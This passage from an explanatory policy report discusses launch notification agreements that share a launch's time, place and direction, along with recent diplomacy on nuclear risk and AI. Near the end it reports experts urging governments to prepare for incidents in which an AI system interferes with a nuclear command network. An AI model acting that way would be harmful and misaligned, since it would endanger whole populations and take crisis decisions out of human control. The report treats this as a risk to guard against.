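The sender can limit what it reveals by sharing a launch's time, place and direction while withholding the raw images and its surveillance of launchers in garrison. This helps the recipient with tactical warning, where false alarms are most dangerous, without helping it carry out a first strike.

Politics is the larger obstacle. On November 19, 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and called for continued dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but according to Al Bayan the announced results did not cover AI in nuclear forces. Perry World House nevertheless thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons together may be easier to reach than agreements on either alone, partly because concern about AI has given governments a new reason to talk. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese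 experts in an unofficial dialogue have urged both governments to prepare for incidents in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network. In such an incident, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. A launch notification agreement would not cover that case, but officers could use the direct line it requires between warning centres to ask the other side what had happened.
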